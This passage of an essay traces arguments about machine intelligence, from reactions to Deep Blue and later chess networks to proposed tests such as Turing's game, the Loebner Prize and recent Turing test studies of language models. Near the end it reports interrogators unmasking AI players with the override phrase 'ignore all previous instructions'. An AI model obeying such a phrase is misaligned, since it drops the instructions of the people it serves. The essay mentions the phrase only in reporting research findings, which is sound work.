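Hofstadter was less convincing when he explained why music and literature were still beyond computers. He said they require a soul, whereas chess lacks deep emotional qualities. This resembles the guess he had just given up, because he was again inferring what a machine would need for an activity from what people need for it. He added that he would find it terrible if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, so hope may have influenced his judgment.

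Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, expected the standard for intelligence to change. He asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or filling in a tax form without being audited.

### Alarmists, deflationists and IBM

In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (1997) sorted the reactions to the second match into two groups, both of which he thought were wrong. Alarmists saw Deep Blue as the forerunner of superhuman intellects that might one day rule us, while deflationists saw it as "an overgrown and overhyped cash register".

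Deep Blue alarmed the columnist Charles Krauthammer. After the first match, he wrote in Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk* that sheer quantity of calculation had turned into quality. He went further after the second match, in *Be Afraid* (1997). Grandmasters had said of the second game that if they hadn't known who was playing, they would have imagined a great human player. Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed a Turing test for chess and that machines might eventually pass it in other areas.

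The grandmasters knew who was playing, however, so nobody had run the test. The blind chess experiment that Turing proposed in 1948 would have been more informative. Krauthammer's reaction nevertheless shows that people can know a machine uses brute force without thinking less of it. He accepted that Deep Blue only calculated, and was frightened because calculation had been enough.

On the other side, David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist whose father had built the Geometry Theorem Machine, wrote in Time while the match was still level that Deep Blue had no more mind than a flowerpot. People need their minds to do arithmetic, he argued, but calculators do it without one, and Deep Blue showed that chess can be played without one too. He suspected that computers could eventually fake any human behaviour, but said they would still have nothing inside. Like Searle, he therefore would not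 have accepted any future achievement as proof of a mind.

IBM also played down Deep Blue's intelligence. McCarty (1997), in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*, quotes the company's website on whether the machine used artificial intelligence. IBM answered that it did not, and said that Deep Blue was less intelligent than the stupidest person and "doesn't think, it reacts".

IBM played down Deep Blue's intelligence, which is unusual for the maker of a machine. Van Gelder thought the company had a commercial reason, because it did not want customers to blame it for humiliating mankind or to associate it with Dr Frankenstein. IBM preferred to talk about traffic control and other everyday jobs that the same computers could do. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, suggested a different motive, that the field's broken promises had tainted the name "AI". Both explanations could be true, and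 neither shows that IBM's engineers disbelieved what the company said.

Some of Deep Blue's developers evidently did not consider their work AI. Three weeks after the 1996 match, John Horgan asked the team about the limits of AI for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, said the project was not AI. He said people call a problem AI before they understand it, and once they do, they can reduce it to an algorithm. Murray Campbell added that playing chess had no bearing on whether computers can think. Tan was relabelling his own machine, much as critics did, before it had won a match.

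Korf called IBM's denial inaccurate. AI researchers had worked on chess from the beginning and had developed both the pruning method and the approximate scoring of positions that Deep Blue relied on. If any technique deserved to be called AI, he wrote, Deep Blue's did. He acknowledged that by "AI" IBM seemed to mean imitating human thought, which Deep Blue did not attempt. Larry Taylor, an AI researcher, was less patient. He wrote "don't take it away from us!" in *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI* (1997), a reply to McCarty on the day after the match.

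Korf and Taylor were arguing about who should get the credit, not whether Deep Blue was intelligent. Taylor happily admitted that it could not talk or tie its shoes. IBM has since gone back to using the term "artificial intelligence" without changing its description of the method. Its current history of the machine attributes Deep Blue's skill to "brute force computing power" but also presents the victory as heralding a future of artificial intelligence.

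### Did the machine search blindly?

Many skeptics argued that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched through millions of moves without understanding the position. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, agreed in his 1997 New York Times article *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that the machine was not intelligent, but he rejected this reason. A year earlier, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

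The argument, he wrote, assumes that only intelligent steps can add up to intelligent behaviour. But any explanation of intelligence has to rely on smaller processes that are not themselves intelligent, or it will be circular. Each neuron in a brain carries out tiny operations, none of which shows any intelligence. The computations of a truly intelligent computer would therefore seem just as blind as Deep Blue's.

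McDermott's reply strengthens Minsky's old point about mechanisms and refutes the argument in its general form. It does not show that Deep Blue was intelligent, since toasters also consist of unintelligent parts. A critic can still object to how a particular machine combines its steps.

Van Gelder disagreed that Deep Blue combined its steps badly. He wrote that any machine that plays chess well has to ignore most of the possible lines of play, and that Deep Blue used knowledge of chess to decide which ones to ignore. He concluded that Deep Blue had some intelligence in one domain.

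He gave chess knowledge too much credit for reducing the number of positions searched, since most of that reduction came from alpha-beta pruning. Knowledge mattered more for scoring positions and choosing which lines to search more deeply.

There is good evidence that this knowledge won games. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (1997), Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata attribute most of the machine's improvement between the matches to chess knowledge, not extra speed. They point out that Kasparov and the watching grandmasters had all noticed a change in its quality of play, especially its ability to adapt to different kinds of position. IBM's publicity wrongly put speed ahead of knowledge. One of its web pages, which Yergin (2005) reposted on a chess forum in *A Blast from the past*, credited Deep Blue with only "a small amount of chess knowledge".

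A deflationist could accept that Deep Blue contained chess knowledge and reply that the knowledge belonged to the grandmasters and engineers who had put it there. IBM's own website quoted a commentator who said that Kasparov was playing "the ghosts of grandmasters past". Kasparov had also learned from coaches and books, but he could learn from his own games too, which Deep Blue mostly could not. This was a better objection to Deep Blue than the complaint that it searched blindly, and nobody could answer it in 1997.

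### Did it matter that people play differently?

Critics also complained that Deep Blue did not play as people do. Kasparov could consider perhaps three positions a second, while Deep Blue could consider well over a hundred million. When people told McDermott that grandmasters do not search like that, he asked how they knew. Usually they knew only that grandmasters are not aware of searching that way, and we are unaware of almost everything our minds do.

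McDermott imagined a grandmaster whose skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 others he has studied. The right one "just occurs" to him, and we call him insightful. If a computer did the same, we would watch it check the 10,000 positions one by one and feel that we had seen through a trick. The results would be the same, so McDermott thought that either both should count as intelligent or neither should.

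The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007). As far as we know, he wrote, Kasparov's brain is also "a massively parallel search engine" with excellent rules of thumb for ignoring unlikely lines. He argued that saying Kasparov uses intuition only means that Kasparov doesn't know how his good moves come to him. Dennett saw no evidence yet that Kasparov's and Deep Blue's methods were very different.

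That goes too far, because Deep Blue searched so much more than a human does that most people would call it a different method. Simon, who had spent decades studying how people solve problems, wrote with Munakata that a human player almost certainly examines no more than a thousand lines before a move. Deep Blue examined tens of billions of positions. Dennett conceded that the two search trees must have had very different shapes. McDermott was more careful, and tended to agree that grandmasters do not search as Deep Blue did.

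Estimates differ on whether Deep Blue or Kasparov used more computation. John McCarthy wrote in 1997 that Deep Blue's level of play took many millions of times as much computing as a human player does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the machine's chess chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer with only a thirtieth of the brain's power. McCarthy seems to have been comparing the moves each player considers, whereas Moravec was comparing the total processing in the machine and the brain. Moravec's figure is very rough because he scaled it up from the nerve cells of the retina. But if he was even approximately right, Kasparov had more computing power than Deep Blue and used most of it for something other than examining chess moves.

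Both sides compared thinking to flight. McDermott said that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter had used flight without flapping to argue that the machine had bypassed thinking altogether. The analogy cannot settle the dispute because the two men disagreed about whether thinking is like flying or like flapping. Deep Blue was thinking if "thinking" means getting certain results, as "flying" does, but not if it means one way of getting them, as "flapping" does.

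Deep Blue's method matters if the goal is to explain human thought, as Simon and Newell had wanted their programs to do. Deep Blue explained little of it. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) quotes Hofstadter making this complaint about AI in general. He said very few people were interested in how human intelligence works, but he still wanted to know what thinking is. The method also matters to anyone who treats chess as a proxy for broader ability.

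### What it would mean to understand chess

People who said that Deep Blue understood nothing meant at least two things. Gelernter meant that it had no inner life, with no desires, no fears and no interest in chess. No chess game could test this, and he thought it would still be true of a machine that did everything people do.

Kasparov wrote in 1996 that computers judge positions mainly by counting material and cannot see the long-term consequences of changes in pawn structure. "If they 'understood' the game they might act differently," he added. By this standard, a machine would show understanding if it gave up material for a lasting advantage without first calculating how to win the material back.

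Deep Blue's designers did not always know why it made a particular move. Campbell said that one could look at some of the lines but never be sure of the exact reason, because the search covered billions of possibilities. Krauthammer found this the most frightening moment of the 1997 match. He made it sound more mysterious than it was, since the designers knew exactly how the program chose moves but could not follow each calculation. McDermott thought that chess masters could read the machine's records perfectly well, and that IBM had refused to show Kasparov the records during the match for that reason.

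Moravec noted that Kasparov repeatedly reported signs of mind in Deep Blue, while its builders saw a large database and great speed. He predicted that the engineers who know advanced robots best will be the last to admit that the machines have real minds, because their inner workings do not look intelligent, just as a brain does not under a microscope. Tan and Campbell fit this pattern, but Simon knew very well how chess programs worked and still called Deep Blue a thinker. Kasparov stopped sensing an alien mind when he learned about the pawn, but a year later he suspected human help. His reports are evidence of how surprising the moves were, which does not quite establish that Deep Blue had a mind.

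### The objection from narrowness

McDermott's own reason for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent was that it could only play chess. It could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up or talk about the game it had just won. He thought the essence of intelligence was breadth, the ability to respond creatively to a wide variety of situations.

Van Gelder traced this objection to René Descartes, who proposed in 1637 that one could tell a machine from a person by holding a conversation with it and by testing it on a range of tasks. Descartes thought machines might do some things better than people, but only the things they were built to do. Deep Blue fit that description, since it could play chess but not draughts.

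Van Gelder did not think that failing Descartes's tests ruled out intelligence. He distinguished formal intelligence, which handles closed domains with exact rules, from common sense, which handles situations where nobody can list the options or say in advance what is relevant. Deep Blue had a great deal of formal intelligence but no common sense. McDermott began his article by calling the machine unintelligent but ended close to van Gelder's position, suggesting that we call it "a 'little bit' intelligent". The two differed mainly over how broad a machine's abilities must be for it to count as intelligent.

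The objection that Deep Blue was narrow was the most useful for predicting what would follow. Someone who accepted it in 1997 would have correctly concluded that Deep Blue's victory did not bring conversation or housework any closer. But the objection was of little use for predicting how long those would take. Van Gelder thought common sense might well take centuries and gave conversation as its classic example, but language models were conversing fluently with millions of people about 25 years later.

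### McCarthy and the racing flies

McCarthy was disappointed for another reason. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review in Science, he asked what anyone had learned from building Deep Blue, not whether it was intelligent. He compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if researchers had concentrated since 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies. "We would have some science," he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

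He named three techniques that human players use and that programs would need for harder problems. The first was forward pruning, which means rejecting unpromising moves without examining them. Early programs did this but sometimes threw away good moves, and around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better. The second was analogy. An early Soviet program detected when a move resembled one that had failed in a parallel position, and skipped it unless something had changed. Later programs rejected the same move millions of times. The third, which chess programs had never done, was partitioning, or analysing the king's side and the queen's side separately and then considering how they interact.

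McCarthy imagined chess on a board 32 squares wide to show what chess programs lacked. People would play almost as well as before because they would divide the board into regions, but programs could no longer search deeply. Go already posed this problem, with up to 361 moves in a position. Computers played it badly, he wrote, because partitioning was "absolutely necessary" and nobody knew how to make a computer do it well.

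McCarthy was somewhat unfair to Deep Blue, and in a footnote to a later version of the review he acknowledged having heard that it did some forward pruning deep in the search. But his general charge was fair, and it followed from Kronrod's old comparison of chess with the fruit fly, not from any change of standard. McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, so that programmers would have to win with better ideas. He also knew why such tournaments were unlikely. In the 1970s he had told a DARPA official that a student's chess program helped with the general problem of recognising complex patterns. The official accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support.

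### AlphaGo and the missing partitions

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. Its main components were neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training adjusts step by step. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search used both networks to explore one line of play at a time, returning most often to the moves that had turned out well so far.

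McCarthy had been right that a Go program could not examine everything. AlphaGo concentrated on a few moves in each position, a flexible form of the forward pruning that chess programmers had given up. But he was wrong that progress depended on someone working out how to program partitioning. AlphaGo's networks took in the whole board, and it had no separate procedure for dividing the board into regions and combining the results. The networks may have learned to do something similar internally, since they process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. If so, his idea that playing Go well requires partitioning could still be right.

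He had also put too much weight on the number of possible moves. With perfectly ordered pruning, a machine that examined as many positions per move as Deep Blue could look about eight half-moves ahead in Go, even with 361 moves to choose from, compared with thirteen in chess. The greater obstacle was scoring the positions at the end of the search. Counting pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning at chess, but no such simple count works in the middle of a Go game. AlphaGo's designers instead trained a network to evaluate positions.

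### Chess with little search, or none

AlphaGo began by studying human games. Its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned chess by playing against itself, so its skill could not be attributed to human grandmasters. Kasparov wrote in late 2018 that it had played more games in a few hours than people have recorded in the history of chess. In a hundred games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while calculating far fewer positions per second.

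Researchers can measure how much such programs still depend on search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between chess programs, some with their search switched off. The tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a public program built on the same ideas. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to win about three-quarters of the available game points.

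| | Move-choosing network alone | Position-scoring network alone | With 400 steps of search per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Search still added more than 400 points to each program's rating, but the programs searched far less than Deep Blue did. Each of their 400 search steps added about one new position, whereas Deep Blue examined billions of positions for each move.

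Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to play without any search. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. The network learned to predict these estimates. To play, it rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating. In fast games against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which the researchers describe as grandmaster level. It could not have memorised the answers, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

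This is strong evidence that good chess does not require billions of calculations at the board. It doesn't show that search was unnecessary, because Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, producing estimates that would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. The network's rating against other programs was also much lower, at 2299. *Amortized Planning* shows that much of the search can be compressed into a network in advance, but with some loss, since the network never quite matched Stockfish.

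Some search may also take place inside the networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) reports that the network that chooses Leela's moves uses information about future moves in certain positions, although nobody programmed it to. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traces this up to seven moves ahead and finds signs that the network evaluates more than one line of play. The depth of this look-ahead depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that habits learned in training can override the look-ahead. The network therefore seems to mix calculation with trained intuition. People describe grandmasters the same way, though the resemblance may be superficial.

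A later version of Leela's network plays at grandmaster level without external search, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The paper's evidence includes five straight wins against a player rated above 2100, which is some way below grandmaster standard.

Conventional search is still at the top of computer chess. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. Stockfish uses the same family of search methods as Deep Blue, but it now scores positions with a small neural network. The strongest chess therefore combines extensive search with learned judgment. Simon had described Deep Blue in much the same way, though its judgment came mostly from its designers.

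### Which objections survived

The complaint about blind search doesn't apply to a network that chooses a good move without any programmed search, and AlphaZero didn't borrow its chess knowledge from people. The complaint that machines play differently from people is now weaker, because AlphaZero, like human players, relies on recognising good positions and searching selectively. However, it learns from more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

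It has become harder to deny that chess programs understand the game in Kasparov's sense. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that recognises fortresses, which are defensive positions that the stronger side cannot break down despite its extra material. Programs that count material and look a limited distance ahead tend to misjudge fortresses, because the stronger side appears to be winning at every depth they can reach. The network evaluated one such position as a draw and found the only move that kept the draw. This is the kind of long-term judgment that Kasparov said computers lacked, although a few well-chosen examples do not prove a general understanding of chess.

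The objection that Deep Blue was too narrow to count as intelligent has held up better than the others. AlphaZero's learning method was broader than Deep Blue's, since it worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi as well as chess. But each trained network played only one game and could not discuss it.

Most of the original objectors had no reason to change their minds after AlphaGo. Searle and Gelernter had based their objections on consciousness, which has nothing to do with how well a program chooses moves. Hofstadter had named music and literature, not Go, as the achievements that would disturb him. Simon and McCarthy died before AlphaGo appeared. McCarthy might have been pleased that researchers such as Jenner and Cruz now use chess much as he wanted, to find out how a system reasons. Chess suits this work because people already know what look-ahead is and can search for it inside a network.

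Kasparov changed his verdict. In 2010 he wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that Deep Blue was intelligent only "the way your programmable alarm clock is intelligent", and that losing to a $10 million alarm clock had not made him feel any better. When he later analyzed the 1997 games with modern programs, he came to respect Deep Blue's team more but thought less of the chess both sides had played.

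Kasparov wrote about AlphaZero quite differently, crediting it with "superior understanding." He noted that it preferred active pieces to extra material, whereas in 1996 he had faulted computers for the opposite preference. AlphaZero therefore met the standard he had applied to earlier machines. He also admitted he was pleased that it had a dynamic, open style like his own, which may have made it easier for him to call its play understanding.

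## Tests proposed before 2010 to fix the standard in advance

Before Deep Blue's 1997 match, people had not agreed on what a victory would show, and they have argued about it ever since. Between 1950 and 2007, several people tried to avoid such arguments by describing in advance what a machine would have to do to count as intelligent. Most also wanted to fix a fault in an earlier test.

### Turing's imitation game

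In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine, which would do well enough if the interrogator misidentified the players as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine competes against a man. Most readers have taken the game as a test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person.

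Typed messages hide the players' looks and voices but let the interrogator bring up almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not mention the mistake, but it would help a machine pass as human, since quick, perfect arithmetic would reveal it. He admitted that the game might be unfair to a machine that thought very differently from a person, but replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well anyway. He therefore treated passing as enough to show intelligence, but not as a requirement for it.

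Turing chose conversation instead of chess because of objections that Jefferson and Polanyi raised between June and December 1949, when two seminars on mind and machine took place at Manchester University. According to Gonçalves, the man and the woman in Turing's game may also have been an answer to Jefferson, who had imagined placing a mechanical turtle beside a real one. Jefferson expected the real turtle to expose the fake, because he thought sexual behaviour depended on hormones. In Turing's game, the woman plays the part of the real turtle. Turing, an enthusiast for thinking machines, therefore made this early change to the criterion to satisfy sceptics, before any machine had met the old one.

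Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with about a billion binary digits of storage would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. This was only a prediction, though people often treat it as the pass mark. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so a machine that fools 30 per cent of interrogators is still noticeably different from a person. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

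Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reads the 30 per cent figure as a vivid description of that change in how people talk. He counts four versions of the game in Turing's paper and notes that Turing never specified how many interrogators to use. He concludes that Turing was offering a thought experiment rather than a procedure, which explains why the details are so loose. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his beliefs would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, so trying it is hardly a misreading.

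### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York theatre equipment manufacturer, complained that people discussed the Turing test but "nobody was doing anything about it". He set up an annual contest with a small prize for the most humanlike program and promised $100,000 for the first to pass the full test. The first contest was held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, describes it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

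The organisers knew that no program could pass as human in an open conversation, so they gave each participant a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The judges were ten members of the public recruited through a newspaper advertisement. Each spent about seven minutes with each of six programs and two people, after faulty equipment had kept two other people out. The judges ranked the participants from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people.

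On average, the judges ranked both people above all the programs, but five of the ten judges took the best program for a human. Joseph Weintraub, who wrote it, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so it seemed to be staying on topic even when its replies were nonsense. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a machine. One of them thought no human could know so much about him.

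Shieber argued that limiting the topic had destroyed the test, because Turing had chosen conversation so that a judge could ask about anything. He also thought the prize had come too early. In 1959 Henry Kremer had offered £5,000 for a human-powered flight around a half-mile figure of eight, and a team won it in 1977. Kremer's prize worked because engineers already understood the science and only had to combine it well. Shieber imagined a similar prize in 1492, awarded every year for the highest flight. The first winner has springs on his shoes, and everyone else starts building bigger springs. Twenty-five years later the committee announces that there has been little progress, although scientists have been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. Robert Epstein, who organised the Boston contest, had told the audience that he had learned how little progress there had been since ELIZA.

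Programs still relied on tricks after the topic limit was removed. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, judges in the late 1990s could talk about anything, but the 1998 winner posed as a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island, which excused much odd conversation. In 1995 Marvin Minsky had urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". The contest continued into the 2010s, and nobody won the $100,000. Shieber and Minsky objected while the programs were still poor, so they were not discounting a success.

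### Originality, expertise and a bet

In 2001 the AI researchers Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by producing something, such as a story, that its own designer cannot explain from the machine's design and stored knowledge. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer had no pretensions to originate anything. The machine must also be able to repeat the process, which rules out a lucky hardware fault. The designer is the judge, so a machine cannot pass by fooling strangers, and the designer is unlikely to fall for tricks that he or she put into the program.

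This makes the reaction of Turing's second observer, who has found out the rules, a condition of the test. A machine no longer passes once someone explains it well enough. Minsky's objection therefore applies, because people would fail too if somebody fully explained the brain. The test may also be too easy for machines that are merely hard to analyse. Turing had wanted to allow for such machines in 1950, when he wrote that engineers might build a machine that worked but be unable to describe satisfactorily how it operated. The designers of a large neural network know its structure and training but can seldom trace a particular sentence to its causes. Whether the network passes depends on how detailed an explanation the test requires.

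In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The stakes are $20,000, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice (Kapor and Kurzweil, *Bet 1*, 2002). *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the detailed rules they agreed on. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human, and it must do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

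These rules avoid the short conversations and vague conditions of earlier contests. They also bind both sides, since a believer and a sceptic accepted them 27 years before the deadline. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, persuaded 33 per cent of the judges in another contest that it was human, and many people announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil kept to the stricter standard, although a looser one would have favoured him. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet was still open in April 2026.

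Edward Feigenbaum, who had built some of the first expert systems, proposed a narrower version of Turing's imitation game in 2003. He thought the original mixed reasoning with small talk and general knowledge of human life. In his test, a leading scientist judges a computer and another leading scientist in the same field. The judge sets problems and asks for explanations, as one would with a colleague. The computer passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart.

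Simple tricks are much less useful against the expert judges in Feigenbaum's test, and a machine doesn't have to make up a personal history to discuss astrophysics. But it still has to hide any ability that a leading scientist lacks. A program that solved every problem in ten seconds would fail unless it delayed its answers. Nobody appears to have run the test as Feigenbaum described it. The Fields medallists admitted that language models can solve major open problems, which is relevant evidence about the reasoning he wanted to test, but nobody checked whether a mathematician could tell the models from a colleague.

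### Jobs and coffee

In a 2005 article called "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at Stanford, proposed replacing imitation with an employment test, in which machines would have to do the jobs that people do for pay. He wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, much as a new employee does, rather than a separate program for each. The test has no pass mark short of complete success. Researchers would measure progress by the share of jobs that machines could do acceptably by employers' ordinary standards.

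Nilsson's test repairs two faults, since a machine gains nothing from pretending to be human and cannot pass by being good at one thing. Later accounts have made the test much easier, contrary to the popular idea that people always move the goalposts to make the standard harder. The encyclopedia entry *Artificial general intelligence* describes the employment test as doing one economically important job at least as well as people do, and adds that AI is already replacing people in fast food and marketing. By that version, a machine that could only take fast-food orders might pass.

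The coffee test has no official version. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says only that people often attribute it to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. As Analytics India Magazine describes it, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A reader's comment on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* sensibly adds that the house should be a random American home and that the robot must use the coffee machine it finds there, not one built into it.

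A machine that makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen needs perception and movement, which text-only tests leave out. Newell and Simon avoided perception in 1956 because it was too hard to simulate, and most of the famous achievements since then have not involved it either. The test still has no agreed number of houses, time limit or rate of breakages, so people could argue after a demonstration about whether success in one tidy kitchen is enough or the robot must succeed in a thousand.

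### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two researchers then working in Switzerland and Australia, set out to find a standard that would not change. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, observed that people had once regarded mental arithmetic as a hallmark of intelligence, and that chess had turned out to be largely a matter of brute-force search. They wanted a definition based on principles that new technology was unlikely to alter. From dozens of existing definitions they extracted the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then wrote it as a formula:

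Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. It can be a person, a program or anything else that receives information and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. After each action it gives the agent an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
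- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 13 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/8,192. An agent that earned half the reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complex one would score 1/16, or about 0.06. A specialist that earned the full reward, but only in the complex environment, would score about 0.0001. Deep Blue scores very low for the same reason. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, because such a program can pick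 up simple patterns in almost any environment.

Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to benefit on average from making the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their range of environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weighting matters because a different one could rank a specialist above a generalist.

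Nobody can calculate the score exactly. To find K, one must rule out every shorter program as a description of the environment, which means checking what each one does. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. Anyone who finds a working description therefore knows that K is no larger than its length, but may never learn whether a shorter one exists. There are also infinitely many environments to test.

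Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a practical test. They wrote that the task is to find better tests, "not to redefine what it is that we are testing for". A practical version could use a sample of environments and a complexity measure that is computable because it also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness tried to build one in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

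The formula scores agents on a scale, with no human judge or pass mark. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on this scale, and suggested they might not score much higher than some learning programs because much of the brain specialises in handling human senses. Someone who thinks people are the clearest example of intelligence could take a low human score as evidence against the definition. The scores also depend somewhat on the programming language used to measure complexity, and changing it can change the ranking of simple agents. People can therefore still disagree about whether the formula defines the right thing, even though it is precise.

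### GPT-4.5 passes for human

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report the results of a simplified imitation game, in which each judge talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Judges took the language model GPT-4 for human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and actual people 67 per cent.

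The next study was closer to Turing's game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each of 1,023 games, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human after at most five minutes. A machine that was indistinguishable from a person would win half the time.

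| Machine | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with basic instructions | 21% |

The researchers included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were not just guessing. The interrogators picked the real person over ELIZA in more than three-quarters of the games, so they were not. Some who mistook ELIZA for the person did so because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI.

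GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the people it played against in both groups, which is more than Turing asked for. Even with only basic instructions, it reached the 30 per cent he had forecast, though 25 years late. But ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fooled 27 per cent of the paid participants, so Turing's figure would have been a poor pass mark.

GPT-4.5's success depended heavily on the character it played. Jones and Bergen told it to be a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who used slang, left out full stops, usually wrote fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much about the world. When the same model played no character, the share of judges who took it for human fell by half. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable system. The results therefore reflect how human a machine seemed more than how intelligent it was, and Jones and Bergen call the Turing test "a test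 of humanlikeness".

"Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" (2025) argues that GPT-4.5 didn't win through style alone, because in each game it had to seem more human than a real person. The paper also points out that adapting to a role is itself an ability. Both points are fair, but the interrogators did little to test anything besides style. They mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They were most accurate when they used two methods that the Loebner rules of 1991 would have banned: writing something strange, or trying a known trick such as telling the players to ignore all previous instructions.

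The character also matters for Gonçalves's point that Turing excluded machines built specifically to pass. For that reason he concluded in 2024 that nobody had ever seen a practical Turing test, but a year later he accepted that language models pass. The models learned language from examples, as Turing had hoped, but instructions about full stops look very much like special preparation.

### GPT-6 Astra and the tests nobody ran

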